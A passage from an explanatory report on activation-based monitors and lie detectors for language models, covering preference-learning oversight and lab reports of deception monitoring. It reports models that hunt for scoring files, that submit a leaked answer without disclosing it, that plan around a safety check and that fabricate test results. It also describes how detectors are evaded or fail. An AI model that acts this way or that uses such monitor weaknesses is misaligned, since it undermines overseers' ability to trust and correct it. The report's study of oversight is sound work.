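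Every mixture also drew on the same two datasets, so the test shows that the monitor works between two known extremes, but not whether it would detect a kind of reward hacking that appears in neither dataset. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and towards the end of Qwen's, so a monitor that read only the first part of the reasoning would be a poor choice for Qwen.

### Lie detectors that guide training

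A monitor could also help before deployment, by preventing training from rewarding lies. Developers often train a model on judgements of which of two responses is better. If the judge believes a lie, the training rewards it. Having a trusted expert check every response would cost too much, so a method called SOLiD uses a lie detector to send only suspicious responses to the expert and the rest to a cheaper judge.

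*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested SOLiD on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer. At a threshold that caught 99% of the lies in the fine-tuning data, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. Larger models' activations also separated honest and deceptive responses more cleanly.

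The remaining 14% shows how far the share of lies a detector catches can fall during training. If the detector had still caught 99% of lies afterwards, at most 1% of responses could have been undetected lies. It must therefore have caught at most 86% of the trained 405-billion-parameter model's lies, and at most 66% of the smallest model's. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) warns that training a model against a detector can teach the model to evade it.

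The detector raised far more false alarms when it was trained on a dataset other than the target, DolusChat. The table shows the share of honest responses it flagged when its threshold was set to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat.

| Detector trained on | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7–14% | 43–67% |

The transferred detectors left about as much deception undetected as the one trained on DolusChat, so the main problem was that they flagged more honest responses. For every 1,000 honest responses from Qwen, the expensive judge would have to review 430 to 670 instead of 19. Changing who wrote the text caused a similar problem. At strict settings, the detector trained on other models' text flagged more than half of the honest on-policy responses, which the 8-billion-parameter model had written itself. Matching the detector's training data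 to the text it would later read reduced the problem.

This setting is much easier than deployment because half of the responses are lies. Each DolusChat example pairs a truthful response with a deceptive one, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, nearly all flags are correct. If only 10 in a million responses were lies, the same detector would give 9 correct flags and about 3,000 false ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that the lies can also be identified from the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text would do better than a probe. They recommend collecting representative, varied training data for the detector before moving to larger models.

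### What laboratories have reported from real use

The activation monitors in Gemini target misuse by users, not deception by the model. The closest published example of large-scale monitoring for deception comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour. It then sampled training transcripts, recorded each feature's highest value and flagged those above the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

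By design, this threshold flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, the same false-alarm rate as in the example above. Anthropic used a Claude model to group the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting groups, such as those in which the monitored model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the monitored model searched for files that might show how its work would be scored, and it eventually found them.

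This was the first time the company had used the method at this scale, and the examples show it can find behaviour worth investigating. The published account does not include the share of flags that were correct or the share of bad behaviour the method missed. The transcripts also came from training, so they don't show how the method would work on conversations with users.

The same system card includes cases from employees' real coding sessions with early versions of the model. In one, instructions barred the model from reading certain database records, but a search that was accidentally too broad returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active during the search. Features for cheating became active only once the answer appeared, and the model then submitted it without mentioning the leak. These activations are consistent with the search being an accident and the submission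 being deliberate cheating. However, the model also wrote that its answer shouldn't look implausibly precise, so a careful reader of its text could have caught the cheating too.

Intent was also hard to infer in another case. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active while the model planned a way around a safety check, but a second tool, which translates activations into text, indicated that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A monitor for strategic deception could flag this case even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone.

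By September 2026, Anthropic was mainly using activations to interpret transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 could not run code but reported results from test runs. The text generated from its activations described the experiment as invented. Such text helps distinguish deliberate fabrication from a mistake, but these cases don't show how many fabrications the method would find by itself, because behavioural monitoring had found the transcripts first.

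These companies' monitors for their own AI agents mostly read text. Anthropic's is a Claude model prompted with what to look for. OpenAI's reads messages, chains of thought, tool calls and tool outputs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news outlet. None of these reports gives a detection or false-alarm rate for a deployed activation monitor that looks for deception.

### For and against relying on such a monitor

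The best argument for using an activation monitor is that it can take little enough compute to check every response, and it is useful even if most of its flags are wrong. In the example above, 9 of about 10,000 flagged responses are deceptive, which makes deception 90 times as common among them as in all traffic. Suppose a language model then reviews the flagged responses, and it too catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses. If the two monitors' errors are independent, about 8 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, and people can read 108 transcripts. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a lie that closely resembles an honest answer may get past both monitors.

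Activations may also become more useful to monitor if text becomes less informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the content of its written reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models, and took this as weak evidence that future reasoning may be harder to monitor. An activation monitor could then provide evidence missing from the text, as with the fabricated test runs. Investigators can often check a flag against logs or files, so a probe can be useful without measuring intent exactly.

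That kind of confirmation isn't always possible. If a monitor flags a model's statement about its own goals, there may be no log showing whether the statement was a lie. Deception monitors may also miss some misaligned models. Haralambiev (2026) argues that deception probes assume a conflict between a model's true goals and its stated behaviour, which some misaligned models may not have.

Finding no confirmed lies is also hard to interpret when nobody knows what share of lies the monitor catches. Suppose a million responses contain ten lies, and reviewers confirm every lie the monitor flags. If the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each lie, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all ten is one in ten billion. If it catches each lie with a probability of 10%, the chance of missing all ten rises to 35%. At a catch rate of 0.1%, roughly what the reversed role-play probe would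 achieve on sandbagging, it is 99%. The operator would then see no confirmed lies and might conclude that the model was honest.

Operators can estimate how often a monitor detects lies by inserting staged ones into real traffic. This would show whether the monitor had stopped working after an update or failed on long tasks. But the estimate applies only to lies like the staged ones, and a monitor that relies on signs of staging would pass the test while missing real deception.
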